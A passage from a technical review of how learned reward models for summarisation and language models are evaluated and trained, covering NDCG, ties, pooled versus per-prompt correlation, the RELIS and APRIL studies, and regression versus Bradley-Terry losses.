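| Worst output first | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.800 | 0.706 | 0.20 |
| Reversed | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.722 | 0.544 | 0.20 |
| Random, on average | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.861 | 0.736 | 0.60 |

The steeper gain gives the five outputs credits of 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1, so the best one gets more credit than the other four combined. Swapping the top two now lowers NDCG by 0.129 instead of 0.036, and the score for a random order falls to 0.74. Ranking the best output last now lowers the score almost as much as ranking the worst one first. With the plain gain, an order that puts the best output last still scores better than a random one.

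NDCG@k is NDCG with a cut-off, which sets the discount to zero below position k. With k = 1 and the gain equal to the true value, NDCG@1 is the true value of the output that best-of-n selection would return, as a share of the best available. It doesn't measure how well the surrogate orders the other outputs. Gao and colleagues used a cut-off at the top 1%, which is 30 of their 3,000 sampled summaries. If the gain is the rank value, a random order averages about 0.50 with this cut-off, compared with 0.92 for the full list. Their learned reward's scores of 0.73 to 0.80 should be compared with a random-order baseline of this kind.

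Wang and colleagues showed that, with a fixed k, NDCG@k does not settle on a stable value as a single list grows, because it depends on only a few items, however long the list is. Setting the cut-off at a constant share of the list, such as the top 1%, avoids this problem. Averaging over many prompts also removes much of the noise, so NDCG@1 can still be useful for a reward model tested on thousands of prompts.

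A slow discount with a sudden cut-off is a more reliable way to favour the top of the list than a steep, smooth discount. In theory, if the discount falls substantially faster than 1/r, the measure does not converge and cannot reliably separate any two ranking functions. In the search experiment, a discount that halved at every position gave the random ranker a score similar to those of the trained ones. The standard logarithmic discount with a cut-off at the top fifth of the list separated the rankers well.

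### Ties

Suppose a surrogate gives the top two of the five outputs the same score and orders the rest correctly. Its accuracy is 0.90 if a tie counts as an error, 0.95 if it counts as half right, and 1 if researchers leave the pair out. NDCG is 1 or 0.964, depending on which of the two the program lists first. Spearman's rho gives tied outputs the average of the ranks they would have had, here 4.5 each. With ties, the short formula for rho is no longer exact, so researchers have to calculate the correlation between the ranks directly.

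Tau has several versions, which differ in how they treat ties. Tau-a divides C − D by the number of all pairs, which gives 0.90 here. Tau-b uses a smaller divisor when there are ties and gives 0.95. *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (2023) describes how translation researchers repeatedly changed their treatment of ties. A version proposed in 2011 ignored ties in the human rankings but penalised ties in the metric's scores, a 2014 version handled ties as a separate group, and in 2022 the field adopted tau-b. A more recent measure counts two scores as equal if their difference is below a set threshold, then gives credit for correctly predicted ties.

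The rule for counting ties matters most for language models that write their scores as text, since they often produce ties. The formal definition of accuracy that Razin and colleagues use counts a surrogate's tie as an error unless the true rewards are also tied. Under this definition, a judge that ties half the pairs and orders the rest correctly gets 50% accuracy, the same as a judge that flips a coin for every pair.

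### One input at a time, or all together

When a test covers many prompts, researchers can calculate a correlation for each prompt and average the results, or pool all the outputs and calculate one correlation. The two methods may even give results with opposite signs.

Suppose three summaries of document A have true rewards of 9, 8 and 7, and three summaries of document B have true rewards of 3, 2 and 1. A surrogate scores A's summaries 7, 8 and 9 and B's summaries 1, 2 and 3, respectively. It reverses the order within each document, so the average rho is −1, and each document's worst summary gets the highest score. The pooled rho across all six summaries is still 0.54, because the surrogate correctly scores all of A's summaries above all of B's.

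Now suppose a second surrogate scores A's summaries 3, 2 and 1 and B's 9, 8 and 7. It ranks the summaries of each document perfectly, so its average rho is 1, but its pooled rho is −0.54. Its only error is in the constant added to each document's scores. Comparisons don't determine that constant, and an error in it does no harm when training a policy.

Real judges show the first pattern in a milder form. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a language-model judge on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. The judge's scores had a pooled correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but a within-prompt correlation of 0.27. The judge also gave equal scores in 67% of the pairwise comparisons. Using it to choose among the four responses captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would achieve over a random choice. In a separate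 test with two responses per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised this share from 21% to 61%.

Pooling is the right test when a decision compares responses across prompts. For example, developers filtering a dataset may keep the best 30% of all responses, regardless of prompt. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) studied this decision with six reward models on 378 prompts, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The selected responses had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each model score the average score of other responses to the same prompt. This left the rankings within each prompt, and therefore every per-prompt measure, unchanged, but the average rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 across the six models.

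The three models trained on comparisons lost at least as much as most of those trained on ratings, and one of them lost the most. Their training loss did not fix the constant for each prompt, yet their scores evidently carried useful information about which prompts had good responses. Developers cannot count on this. In a controlled experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models with squared error and removed the part of the loss that ties a prompt's average score to its average rating. Accuracy within prompts rose slightly, from 0.753 to 0.761 for the larger model, but the selected responses were rated 0.118 points lower.

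*Ties Matter* (2023), a paper on evaluating translation metrics, lists correlations over all translations together, over the translations of each source sentence, and over the translations by each system. It reports that the field's annual metrics competition traditionally grouped by source sentence, switched to pooling all translations in 2021, and reported all three correlations in 2022. For a surrogate that will train a policy, grouping by input is usually closest to how the surrogate will be used, because the policy chooses among outputs for a given input.

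### Accuracy by the size of the gap

In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict rewards for 24 simulated robot manipulation tasks, such as opening a door or pressing a button. The network takes two camera images and a written goal, and returns one number. A formula computes the true reward from the exact positions of objects in the simulator. The researchers fitted the network to comparisons with a cross-entropy loss, so they checked the order of its predictions instead of their raw values.

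They reported accuracy separately for pairs with different gaps in true reward. Accuracy was above 80% for gaps between 0.06 and 0.7, on a scale normalised within each task. It fell for the widest gaps, which one would expect to be the easiest. The data included robots that solved a task and then began to move at random, and an object slipping from the gripper can change the true reward sharply while the image hardly changes. A single overall accuracy would have hidden this weakness on the pairs where a mistake loses the most reward.

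Krack and colleagues also calculated tau within each recorded run of the robot and found that it was much lower for runs with random movements than for expert runs. Rewards stay low throughout a random run, so their order depends on small differences. A policy learning from scratch begins with nearly random movements, so the surrogate is least reliable at the start of training.

On a task held out of training, closing a drawer, accuracy dropped from 0.93 to 0.51 and tau from 0.82 to 0.47. Accuracy included pairs from different runs, while tau compared only moments within a run and adjusted for ties. If both had used the same pairs without ties, an accuracy of 0.51 would have meant a tau of 0.02. The true reward for this task is also nearly binary. It stays at zero for almost all of a random run while the network's predictions rise and fall, so there is hardly any true order to recover. On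 expert runs alone, tau was 0.72.

### Outputs, systems and reward models

A reported "correlation with human judgement" may be calculated across outputs, systems or reward models, and correlations of different kinds are not comparable. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses all three kinds.

At the level of outputs, they measured how often a reward model agreed with a person's choice between two responses to the same prompt. The 16,038 choices came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on answers from anonymous language models. One of the best reward models, Athene-RM-70B, agreed with 66.6% of them.

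The responses came from 20 language models, so the researchers could also rank these systems by how often each reward model preferred their responses, and compare that ranking with the one from human votes. Athene-RM-70B had a rho of 0.93 on this test. The two figures are compatible because each system took part in about 1,600 comparisons on average, and errors on individual responses largely cancelled out. A bias that favours the same system every time, such as scoring long answers too highly, would not cancel. A high correlation at the level of systems is good evidence that a surrogate can rank them, but much weaker evidence that it can guide a policy towards the better of two similar responses.

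Translation research also distinguishes the system level from the segment level. System-level accuracy is the share of system pairs for which the metric and human raters agree on which system is better. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the official system-level measure in the 2024 and 2025 competitions also used scores for individual segments, to estimate the statistical confidence in each difference between systems.

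Finally, researchers can rank the reward models, once by their test scores and once by the quality of the policies they produce. Frick and colleagues trained a policy with each of nine reward models and collected 12,190 human votes on the results. Accuracy on individual pairs tracked the policies' ranking best, while rho over the 20 systems had almost no relation to it. With only nine models, a rho of 0.5 between the two rankings could easily arise by chance, because rho has a standard deviation of 0.35 for random orders of nine items.

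### Training for a ranking measure

Gradient descent cannot optimise these measures directly. A small change in a score usually leaves the order unchanged, so the slope is zero almost everywhere, and the measure jumps when two outputs change places. Gradient descent needs a smoother loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy. A loss is consistent with a measure if minimising it, given unlimited data, leads to the best ranking by that measure.

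Wang and colleagues review what was known in 2013. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan had proved in 2010 that no convex loss is consistent with pairwise disagreement, the counterpart of ranking accuracy. Convex losses, such as cross-entropy and the margin loss, are functions of the scores with no false minima where the fit could get stuck. Ravikumar, Tewari and Yang showed in 2011 that consistent losses do exist for NDCG. Under a slightly stricter definition of consistency, these losses are all Bregman distances, a family whose best-known member is squared error.

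These theorems describe the worst case, in which judgements may follow any pattern, including circular preferences. In that case, they seem to favour regression on scores for anyone who cares most about the top of the list. If instead the Bradley-Terry model holds and the comparisons connect all the outputs, minimising cross-entropy recovers the true differences in reward as the data grow, so the ranking becomes perfect by every measure.

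## What did the summarisation study that joined these steps find?

RELIS, the summarisation system Gao and colleagues built in 2019, learns one reward function from documents that already have reference summaries. It then uses that function to train a separate policy for each new group of documents. RELIS grew out of an earlier system, APRIL, which learned its reward from the person who wanted the summary.

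### APRIL: learning from one reader

Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018) designed *APRIL* to adapt a summary to one reader without taking much of the reader's time. An earlier method, SPPI (Structured Prediction from Partial Information), had needed hundreds of thousands of comparisons on other language tasks, even with simulated users who never made a mistake. SPPI used each comparison for one small update and then discarded it. APRIL keeps all the comparisons, fits a Bradley-Terry reward to them, and trains a policy on that reward. The learned reward can score thousands of summaries during training without more input from the reader.

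With so few comparisons, it matters which pairs the reader sees. APRIL draws 10,000 random summaries of the documents in advance and takes its pairs from this pool. The researchers tried four ways of choosing them:

- Random sampling picks any two summaries.
- SPPI's rule favours pairs with a large gap in estimated reward. These are easy to judge, but they do little to separate the best summaries from the merely good ones.
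- Uncertainty sampling picks summaries whose estimated probability of being the best is closest to one half.
- A method by Jamieson and Nowak assumes that quality depends on a summary's distance from an unknown reference point, and picks pairs that narrow down where the point lies.

The learned reward was a linear function of 200 features, and ten comparisons are far too few to determine that many coefficients. The researchers therefore mixed it with a hand-made reward by Ryang and Abekawa (2012), giving the learned reward a weight of 0.3 after 10 comparisons and 0.7 after 100. When they used the learned reward alone, none of the four methods beat the hand-made reward after ten comparisons.

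In the simulations, the user preferred whichever summary scored higher on a mix of three versions of ROUGE. The researchers then used rho to measure how well the learned ranking of the 10,000 summaries matched the ranking by that score. On DUC'04, a set of news articles from the Document Understanding Conferences, the hand-made reward had a rho of 0.304. With uncertainty sampling and a user who never made a mistake, rho rose to 0.370 after 10 comparisons and 0.587 after 100. With random pairs instead, rho reached only 0.377 after 100 comparisons. When the user often confused summaries of similar quality, 100 comparisons chosen by uncertainty sampling gave a rho of 0.331.

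The summaries' ROUGE-1 scores did not rise in proportion to rho. On a scale from 0 to 100, the policy scored 37.2 with the hand-made reward, 41.0 after 10 error-free comparisons and 41.5 after 100. The first ten comparisons raised rho by 0.07 and ROUGE-1 by 3.8 points, while the next ninety raised rho by 0.22 but ROUGE-1 by only 0.5 points. SPPI scored 39.2 after 100 comparisons.

Seven people also compared summaries from APRIL and SPPI on three topics, and all preferred APRIL's every time. But the simulated user had supplied the ten comparisons used to produce each summary, so this test did not show whether real readers could guide the system.

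### Tests with real readers

In *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation*, Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2019) first checked how reliable people's comparisons were. Twelve people each compared ten pairs of summaries, taking 43 seconds per pair on average. Another form of feedback, marking the important word pairs in a single summary, took them 102 seconds.

People chose the summary with the higher ROUGE score more often when the two scores were further apart. On a scale from 0 to 10, seven of the twelve people chose the higher-scoring summary in a pair with a gap of about 1, and all twelve did in a pair with a gap of about 5. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to these choices. The model divides the gap by a noise parameter, which they estimated at 2.14. It predicts that people would choose the higher-scoring summary 62% of the time for the first pair and 91% for the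 second.

The system learned far less from a simulated user with this much noise than from a perfect one. On the DUC'01 data, 100 comparisons raised rho from 0.19 to 0.32. The best simple way of choosing pairs was now to show the user a summary as different as possible from the one they had just read. Each comparison after the first required only one new summary, so ten comparisons meant reading 11 summaries, compared with 20 for SPPI.

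Seven people then made ten comparisons on each of three topics and chose between a summary based partly on their own answers and one based on the hand-made reward alone. They preferred the summary based partly on their answers 86%, 71% and 57% of the time on the three topics. The 57% was a majority of only four to three. On that topic, the summaries based partly on people's answers had a lower average ROUGE-based score than the others, even though most people preferred them.

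It is unclear how many comparisons a reader must make before the system improves noticeably. The 2018 paper reported significant gains from 10, but the RELIS paper cites it as showing that at least 50 are needed.

### The design of RELIS

APRIL has to question a reader about every new topic, whereas RELIS learns its reward in advance and carries only that reward over to new documents. Many other systems also learn in advance, but they learn a single policy that has to work for every document.

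The experiment used three DUC datasets with 30, 59 and 50 clusters, which are groups of news articles. Gao and colleagues trained the surrogate reward on two datasets and tested it on the third, rotating them so that each was the test set once. The true reward was ROUGE-1 recall plus twice ROUGE-2 recall.

The researchers built the 3,000 summaries for each training cluster by adding random sentences until they reached the length limit. Larger samples did not significantly improve the ranking. The pairwise losses used 100,000 pairs, roughly a thousand per cluster. In preliminary tests, a million pairs did not help and made training much slower, while 10,000 made the ranking significantly worse.

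Some of the hand-designed features in the linear reward measured how closely the words, word pairs and names in a summary matched those in the documents. Others measured repetition, the share of names, or how distinctive the words were. Adding features from two neural networks made the ranking worse. Gao and colleagues explain that these networks took only the summary as input, so their features could not show how well it covered the documents.

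RELIS trained the policy with temporal difference learning, which estimates how promising each unfinished summary is. The program starts with an empty summary and adds one sentence at a time until it chooses to stop. It is more likely to add sentences that lead to more promising drafts. When it stops, it receives a reward equal to the summary's rank under the learned function and updates its estimates for the drafts along the way. Summaries that exceed the length limit receive a negative reward.

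Unfinished drafts receive no reward. *Fear the REAPER* (Rioux, Hasan and Chali, 2014) had tested giving a reward after every sentence instead, and ROUGE-1 fell from 39.8 to 33.0.

### How well the learned reward ranked summaries

Gao and colleagues compared the learned reward with three hand-made ones. ASRL, by Ryang and Abekawa, scores summaries by how often their words occur in the documents and how rare those words are elsewhere. REAPER, by Rioux and colleagues, counts phrases that a summary shares with the documents. JS (Jensen-Shannon divergence) compares the summary's word distribution with that of the documents. NDCG here covers only the top 1% of the ranking.

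| Reward | Rho, DUC'01 | Rho, DUC'02 | Rho, DUC'04 | NDCG, DUC'01 | NDCG, DUC'02 | NDCG, DUC'04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRL | 0.176 | 0.131 | 0.145 | 0.555 | 0.537 | 0.558 |
| REAPER | 0.316 | 0.301 | 0.372 | 0.638 | 0.639 | 0.701 |
| JS | 0.549 | 0.525 | 0.570 | 0.736 | 0.700 | 0.763 |
| RELIS | 0.601 | 0.560 | 0.617 | 0.764 | 0.727 | 0.802 |

The learned reward was significantly better than all three, but it beat JS by only 0.035 to 0.052 in rho. JS divergence was also one of the features in the learned function, so much of the learned reward's success may come from a feature that already worked well by itself, with the other features adding a modest improvement.

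The four losses (squared error, cross-entropy and the two margin losses) did not produce significantly different results, but cross-entropy was consistently slightly ahead, so the researchers used it for everything else. The main text omits the figures for each loss and the gain function for NDCG. Without the gain function, the NDCG scores are harder to interpret. ASRL's scores of 0.54 to 0.56 are close to the 0.50 that a random order would average if the gain were the rank value.

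This is weak evidence that the choice of loss doesn't matter in general. The function was linear, and the oracle was a formula that gave consistent comparisons. With 100,000 error-free comparisons, quite different losses are likely to produce similar weights. The results could differ much more between losses if a neural network were fitted to fewer, inconsistent human choices.

### How good the summaries were

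The next table lists the ROUGE scores that Gao and colleagues reported for the final summaries, rounded to one decimal place. ROUGE-1 is before the slash and ROUGE-2 is after it. In the table, REAPER is a policy trained on the hand-made reward of the same name. DeepTD is a single neural policy for all documents, trained directly on the true ROUGE reward. TCSum and SRSum are neural systems that don't use reinforcement learning.

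| System | DUC'01 | DUC'02 | DUC'04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTD | 28.7 / 6.0 | 31.6 / 7.1 | 33.6 / 8.0 |
| REAPER | 32.4 / 6.8 | 35.0 / 8.1 | 37.2 / 8.6 |
| RELIS | 34.7 / 8.7 | 37.1 / 9.1 | 39.3 / 10.7 |
| TCSum | 36.5 / 7.7 | 36.9 / 8.6 | 38.3 / 9.7 |
| SRSum | 36.0 / 8.4 | 38.9 / 10.3 | 39.3 / 10.7 |

DeepTD had the most accurate reward during training and the worst results. Gao and colleagues attribute this to a lack of data, because a policy that must work for every document needs far more examples than the DUC datasets contain. RELIS had a less accurate reward but could use it on the test documents, where the true reward wasn't available because it requires reference summaries.

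RELIS and SRSum scored almost the same on DUC'04, which supports Gao and colleagues' description of RELIS as on a par with the neural systems, but SRSum was clearly ahead on DUC'02. TCSum had the advantage of training on 1.8 million extra news articles with topic labels. Without this extra training, it scored lower than RELIS on all three datasets.

RELIS was much faster to train, taking 2 seconds per training cluster compared with 810 for SRSum and 1,560 for DeepTD on the same four-core computer without a graphics processor. For each new cluster of documents, SRSum needed 7 seconds, while RELIS needed 34 because it had to train a policy each time. At these speeds, RELIS takes less total time than SRSum until there are about 30 new clusters for every training cluster.

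### The comparison with REAPER

The comparison with REAPER best isolates the effect of the learned reward, because REAPER used the same learning algorithm as RELIS and also trained a new policy for each cluster. Replacing the hand-made reward with the learned one raised ROUGE-1 by 2.1 to 2.3 points and ROUGE-2 by 1.0 to 2.1 points. The paper attributes the gain to the better reward.

Rioux and colleagues had made a similar comparison five years earlier. Their reward adds up each sentence's relevance and subtracts a penalty for sentences that repeat one another. A sentence counts as relevant if it shares phrases with the documents, especially two-word phrases, or comes early in an article. They kept ASRL's algorithm and features but replaced its reward with their own, then compared their results with ASRL's published scores. On DUC'04, ROUGE-1 rose from 39.0 to 40.3 and ROUGE-2 from 9.5 to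 11.4. These scores can't be compared with those in the table, because Rioux and colleagues left common words out of the calculation and used a different length limit.

It is not certain which hand-made reward produced the REAPER results in the RELIS paper. Five of the six figures match, to within rounding, the scores that Gao and colleagues reported in 2018 for a policy trained on Ryang and Abekawa's reward, ASRL, and the sixth differs by less than 0.1 points. Two different rewards are unlikely to give such similar results, so one of the papers may have mislabelled its baseline. The learned reward beats the baseline in either case, but the gain in ROUGE on DUC'04 might correspond to an increase in rho to 0.617 from either 0.372 or 0.145.

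The experiment also did not train a policy on JS, the best of the hand-made rewards, so it does not show whether an improvement of about 0.05 in rho leads to better summaries. The comparison with REAPER shows only that a much better ranking helped.

Results from APRIL suggest that rho alone is a poor guide to how good the resulting summaries will be. After ten error-free comparisons on DUC'04, APRIL's reward had a rho of 0.370, almost the same as REAPER's 0.372 and far below RELIS's 0.617. Yet its policy scored higher than both REAPER's and RELIS's, with 41.0 on ROUGE-1 and 11.6 on ROUGE-2. The two studies used slightly different mixes of ROUGE and different samples of summaries, and they may have trained their policies for different lengths of time. APRIL's simulated user also used the reference summaries of the test documents, which RELIS did not have access to. Even so, if rho captured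 everything that matters about a reward, a reward with a much lower rho should not have produced better summaries.

### How much room was left

Gao and colleagues also trained policies on the true ROUGE-based reward, using the test documents' reference summaries. This shows what temporal difference learning could achieve with a nearly ideal reward. On DUC'04, the standard linear version scored 47.3 on ROUGE-1 and 17.4 on ROUGE-2.

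Across the three datasets and two ROUGE measures, RELIS closed only 10% to 24% of the gap between REAPER and this ceiling. The comparison is approximate because the reward behind the ceiling also included a third version of ROUGE. But even with a rho of about 0.6, RELIS missed most of the possible improvement.

A stronger learning algorithm helped little when the reward was poor. When the researchers replaced the linear value estimates with a neural network, ROUGE-1 on DUC'04 rose from 47.3 to 49.2 with the true reward, but only from 38.4 to 38.8 with a reward learned from ten noisy comparisons. With 100 comparisons, the gain was 1.6 points. Gao and colleagues conclude that noise in the reward had limited the benefit of the better algorithm.

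### Random summaries are an easy test

Gao and colleagues measured rho on randomly generated summaries, but a policy is trained to produce unusually good ones. A surrogate can have a high rho on a random sample because it ranks decent summaries above poor ones, even if it doesn't rank the best of the decent ones first.

Peyrard (2019), in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, found a large difference of this kind between automatic metrics. He used a search algorithm to produce about 1,760 summaries per topic, ranging from random ones to some of the highest-scoring it could find for each metric. Over the whole range, the tau between ROUGE-2 and a version of JS that uses reference summaries was 0.871. It fell to 0.284 when he kept only the summaries that beat a standard baseline on at least one metric, about 100 per topic. For ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, which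 is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share, tau fell from 0.708 to −0.187.

The learned reward in RELIS is also a metric, but it has to predict ROUGE without seeing the reference summaries. If two metrics that both count word pairs in the same references agree so little about good summaries, the learned reward probably loses much of its accuracy on those summaries too.

In *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues repeated Peyrard's experiments and found that metrics disagree within any narrow range of scores, including among poor summaries. They suggest that summaries with similar scores are hard to rank because they resemble one another. This would mean that good summaries aren't a special case. But a policy that has learned to avoid poor summaries chooses within a narrow range, so a correlation over the full range would still overstate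 how well the surrogate can guide it.

NDCG on the top 1% is more relevant to the policy, but it still covers only random summaries. If there are 20 billion ways to choose five sentences, the top 1% contains about 200 million summaries, and a good policy should find ones far better than most of these. The paper proves that a sufficiently accurate ranking leads to a near-optimal policy, but the proof assumes a limit on the largest error in any possible summary's rank, and a sample of random summaries cannot establish that limit.

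Measuring rho on summaries from the trained policies would have been a more direct test. It would have taken little extra work, because the true reward was easy to compute.

### ROUGE was both the oracle and the judge

The study used ROUGE scores as the judgements for fitting the reward and also to evaluate the final summaries. This fairly tested whether the reward generalised to new documents, since the reference summaries of the test clusters weren't used in training. But it couldn't show whether the policy had learned to produce text that scores highly on ROUGE but that readers dislike. No people judged the RELIS summaries, and ROUGE scores agree only weakly with human ratings.

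Gao and colleagues suggested using RELIS as a starting point for a system like APRIL. The reward learned from earlier documents would replace the hand-made one, and a few comparisons from each reader would then adjust it to that person's needs.

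## Does the choice of loss change how well the ranking is recovered?

In most experiments, the choice of loss changes the ranking less than the choice of network or judgements does. But under some conditions, the loss determines whether the surrogate can rank outputs at all.

The choice of loss is separate from the choice of what kind of feedback to collect. People may rate more reliably than they compare, or the reverse, but the choice of loss comes after the judgements have been collected. Anyone who has ratings can fit them directly or turn them into pairs first. Someone who has only comparisons can't use squared error on scores, but can still choose among several pairwise losses.

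To isolate the effect of the loss, an experiment must keep the judgements the same. Gao and colleagues did this with RELIS and found that four losses performed almost equally well. But some of the best-known comparisons changed both the loss and the feedback.

### Robots and Atari games

In a 2017 experiment, Christiano and colleagues replaced their synthetic oracle's choices with scores. Each score was the true total reward for a clip, and they fitted the reward function to these scores with squared error. They used 700 synthetic labels for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, then measured how much true reward the trained policy earned.

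On the robot tasks, training on comparisons worked much better than training on the true totals, even though the totals contain all the information in comparisons of the same clips. The researchers thought this was because the size of the rewards varied so much. A 5% error on a clip worth 1,000 points adds 2,500 to the squared error. Swapping the predictions for two clips worth 3 points and 1 point adds only 8, although it reverses their order. Fitting the totals therefore concentrates on the largest rewards, while a comparison counts the same at any scale.

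The Atari experiments used clipped rewards, so the network effectively predicted only whether a reward was positive or negative. Comparisons and regression gave clearly different results on individual games, but neither was consistently better. Comparisons may therefore have done better on the robot tasks because the regression targets were badly scaled, not because regression is generally weaker. Gao and colleagues later avoided this scaling problem by using ranks as targets.

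These results also come from complete training runs, in which the researchers kept refitting the reward as the policy changed, so they don't show how accurately the reward learned with each loss ranks a fixed set of clips.

### Human ratings of summaries

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) applied both losses to the same human ratings. The data covered 500 news articles, each with four summaries from summarisation systems and one from a person. Five crowd workers rated the overall quality of each summary from −1 to 1, and their average rating was used as the true score.

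With squared error, the network learned to predict the average rating. With cross-entropy, it learned from the ten pairs of summaries for each article, though pairs with equal ratings added nothing to the loss. The researchers tried two designs. One was a standard network that took numerical encodings of the article and the summary and returned a score. The other, SimRed, measured how similar the summary's sentences were to the article's and subtracted a penalty for repetition. They tested each design with three text encoders, including BERT, a pretrained language model. The table gives the average rho on held-out articles.

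| Design and text encoder | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, convolutional | 0.311 | 0.318 |
| Standard, averaged word vectors | 0.313 | 0.354 |
| Standard, BERT | 0.487 | 0.505 |
| SimRed, convolutional | 0.340 | 0.396 |
| SimRed, averaged word vectors | 0.354 | 0.370 |
| SimRed, BERT | 0.266 | 0.325 |

Cross-entropy gave the higher rho in all six cases. If the two losses were equally good, cross-entropy would come out ahead in all of six independent tests only 1 time in 64. These tests weren't independent, because they used the same ratings, but the pattern is still some evidence for cross-entropy.

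The gains ranged from 0.007 to 0.059. Replacing the convolutional encoder with BERT in the standard network raised rho by about 0.18 with either loss. The researchers reported that their best model significantly outperformed models with other designs or encoders, but they did not claim a significant advantage over the same BERT network fitted with squared error. An older model with hand-designed features did slightly worse with cross-entropy (0.175) than with squared error (0.177).

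Cross-entropy also lowered the ordinary correlation between predicted and true scores for two of the six networks. This is unsurprising, because cross-entropy does not train the networks to reproduce the ratings themselves.

All six networks except SimRed with BERT beat every version of ROUGE under both losses. ROUGE had a rho of 0.26 to 0.29 with the same ratings, although it used the reference summaries and the networks did not. The researchers also checked how well each reward identified good summaries, defined as those that had an average rating of at least 0.5 and ranked in the top two for their article. About 40% of the summaries that ROUGE identified as good met this definition, compared with 56% for the best learned reward.

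They then used that reward to train two summarisation systems. The first picks sentences from the article. They trained it with the neural version of the learning algorithm in RELIS, plus a small bonus for choosing any of the first three sentences. Five people rated its summaries of 30 articles on a scale from 1 to 3, and the average was 2.52. Two earlier systems trained on ROUGE averaged 2.27 and 1.66, although both had higher ROUGE scores.

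The second test was better controlled because it trained the same system, which selects sentences and then rewrites them, with two different rewards. Three people rated summaries of 20 articles, and the average rating was 2.20 with the learned reward and 1.75 with ROUGE. Training on the learned reward produced the higher-rated summary for 15 articles, and training on ROUGE did so for three. Six of the summaries from the ROUGE-trained system repeated sentences, compared with two from the system trained on the learned reward.

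These samples are small, but they suggest that a reward learned from human ratings is a better training signal than ROUGE. They provide no evidence about the choice of loss, because the researchers did not train a policy on any of the rewards fitted with squared error.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

Both of these experiments predate reward models built on large language models. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA repeated the comparison with a 70-billion-parameter model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024). They argued that nobody had compared regression and Bradley-Terry models fairly, because public datasets contained either ratings or comparisons but not both for the same responses.

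Their annotators rated each of two responses to a prompt on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities. They then had to choose one response, with no option to declare a tie, and mark it as slightly better, better or much better. Three to five people judged most pairs, and the researchers dropped pairs on which they disagreed widely or had no clear preference on average. This left 6,766 comparisons for training.

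Besides ordinary cross-entropy and the version with a margin, the researchers tried a new loss that multiplies the cross-entropy by the strength of the preference:

L = −m log σ(d)

Here d is the score gap and m is 1, 2 or 3. The weighted loss concentrates on serious mistakes, while the Llama 2 margin keeps pushing apart outputs that are already well separated. For a strong preference (m = 3) that the surrogate has reversed by 3 points, the slope of the weighted loss is −2.86, compared with −1.00 for the loss with a margin. If the surrogate has the pair in the right order by 3 points, the slopes are −0.14 and −0.50 respectively.

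The next table gives each model's accuracy on RewardBench, as a percentage averaged over its four categories. "Converted ratings" are ratings turned into pairs.

| Judgements | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | Squared error | 93.0 |
| Comparisons | Cross-entropy | 91.5 |
| Comparisons | Cross-entropy with margin | 91.5 |
| Comparisons | Weighted cross-entropy | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then comparisons | Squared error, then weighted cross-entropy | 93.7 |
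| Ratings, then converted ratings | Squared error, then weighted cross-entropy | 92.9 |
| Comparisons, then ratings | Weighted cross-entropy, then squared error | 92.2 |

The best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model are practically tied. On RewardBench's 2,985 prompts, an accuracy of about 93% has a standard error of roughly half a point. Each model's learning rate and training checkpoint were also chosen using RewardBench, which makes small differences even less reliable.

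Ordinary cross-entropy and regression tied overall but differed more within individual categories. Cross-entropy scored higher on reasoning (97.9 vs. 95.8) but lower on safety (90.5 vs. 94.6).

Fitting the ratings first and the comparisons second gave the best result in the table, and moving the model's parameters further in the direction of the second stage raised accuracy to 94.1. Most of the gain probably came from the new judgements rather than from combining two losses. Accuracy stayed at about 93 when the second stage applied the same loss to pairs made from the old ratings, and rose only when it used new comparisons. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one response, and regression on those ratings could not learn that preference.

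The order of the stages also mattered. A regression model predicts scores between 0 and 4, which is a reasonable starting point for learning comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model's scores ran from about −35 to 5, so regression that starts from that model makes very large errors at first. The researchers attribute the result of 92.2 to these errors.

The team found a similar pattern with direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Policies trained with the ordinary, margin and weighted losses scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult prompts. Replacing the real comparisons with ratings converted into comparisons had a larger effect than changing the loss, lowering the score from 52.8 to 47.7.

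### A plain classifier instead of Bradley-Terry

Sun and colleagues questioned whether learning from comparisons requires the Bradley-Terry model. They argue that a surrogate only needs to order outputs correctly, which they call order consistency. It doesn't need to predict how often judges will prefer one output to another, which may be harder.

Their alternative splits each pair into two separate examples, labelling the preferred response "win" and the rejected response "loss". An ordinary classifier learns to predict the label from the prompt and that response alone. The surrogate reward is the classifier's log-odds of a win. Almost any classifier works, including decision trees, which don't fit easily into the Bradley-Terry set-up.

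This works because better responses win more often. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the judges, the probability that response y wins against a random rival y′ for the same prompt is

P(y wins) = average over y′ of σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

Every term in the average rises with r(x, y), so the win probabilities have the same order as the true rewards. For example, if a prompt's three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and each is equally likely to be drawn as the rival, their win probabilities are 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30. The log-odds are 0.87, 0 and −0.87, so the order is preserved but the gaps shrink from 1 to 0.87.

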